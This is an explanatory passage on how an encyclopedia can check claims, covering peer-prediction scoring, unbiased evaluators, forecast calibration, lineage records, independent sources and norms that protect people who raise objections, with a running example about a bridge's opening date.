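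Peer prediction also rewards agents for agreeing with each other on unchecked items. Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, adding it doesn't reduce the minimum amount of checking for any of the peer-prediction systems they examined. In the bridge example, it can increase the amount needed. An editor whose colleagues all copy the newspapers loses points by disagreeing with them on unchecked dates, so she will consult the ledger only if p exceeds about 65%. When p is between 22% and 65%, the editors would be better off if they all consulted the ledger, but they may keep copying the newspapers.

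The three researchers had already used the simpler system for three years to grade coursework in a large class, and reported that it worked well. Their theory assumes that the trusted evaluators, though not always right, have no systematic bias. If the teaching assistants also favoured long essays, students would learn to reward length. The theory is also about people who respond to rewards, so it is less relevant to volunteers who write about bridges because they enjoy the subject.

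### Claims that nobody can check

Some claims have a correct answer that can't be checked. If the toll ledger had burned, the bridge would still have opened in 1933, but every surviving document might give 1932. The encyclopedia could then only report 1932 as the documented date and explain that the documents all go back to one press notice.

Nobody can yet check a forecast that the bridge will close by 2040 against the facts, but people can check the forecaster's record. About 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance should have happened. This check works only if she wrote down her forecasts in advance and couldn't edit them afterwards, both of which a conduct rule can require.

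Other claims are partly factual. To decide whether this was the county's first modern bridge, editors can check the age and material of each bridge, but they also have to agree on what "modern" means. Whether it was worth building depends on values as well as facts. The cost and the number of crossings are facts, but no measurement shows how much the crossings should count against the homes that the builders demolished. On questions like this, an encyclopedia can describe the main views and say who holds them, and editors rely mostly on rules about fair discussion.

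Conduct rules can also help with checkable claims by making them easier to check. For example, if agents must record each claim's lineage, one check of the press notice tests every date that came from it. Without such records, people may have to repeat the original work. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 AI research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

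Independent sources help people decide which facts to check. Two independent sources that are each wrong one time in ten, as in the earlier example, disagree about 18% of the opening dates. If somebody checks those dates and corrects the errors, the only wrong dates left are the 1% where both sources made the same mistake. If one source had copied the other, they would never disagree, and 10% of the dates would be wrong with nothing to show which.

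Rules can also protect people who object. Simpson was free to publish his counterexample to Voevodsky's theorem, and mathematicians stopped relying on it about 15 years before Voevodsky accepted that it was false. A stronger norm requiring authors to answer specific objections in public might have led him to recheck his proof sooner.
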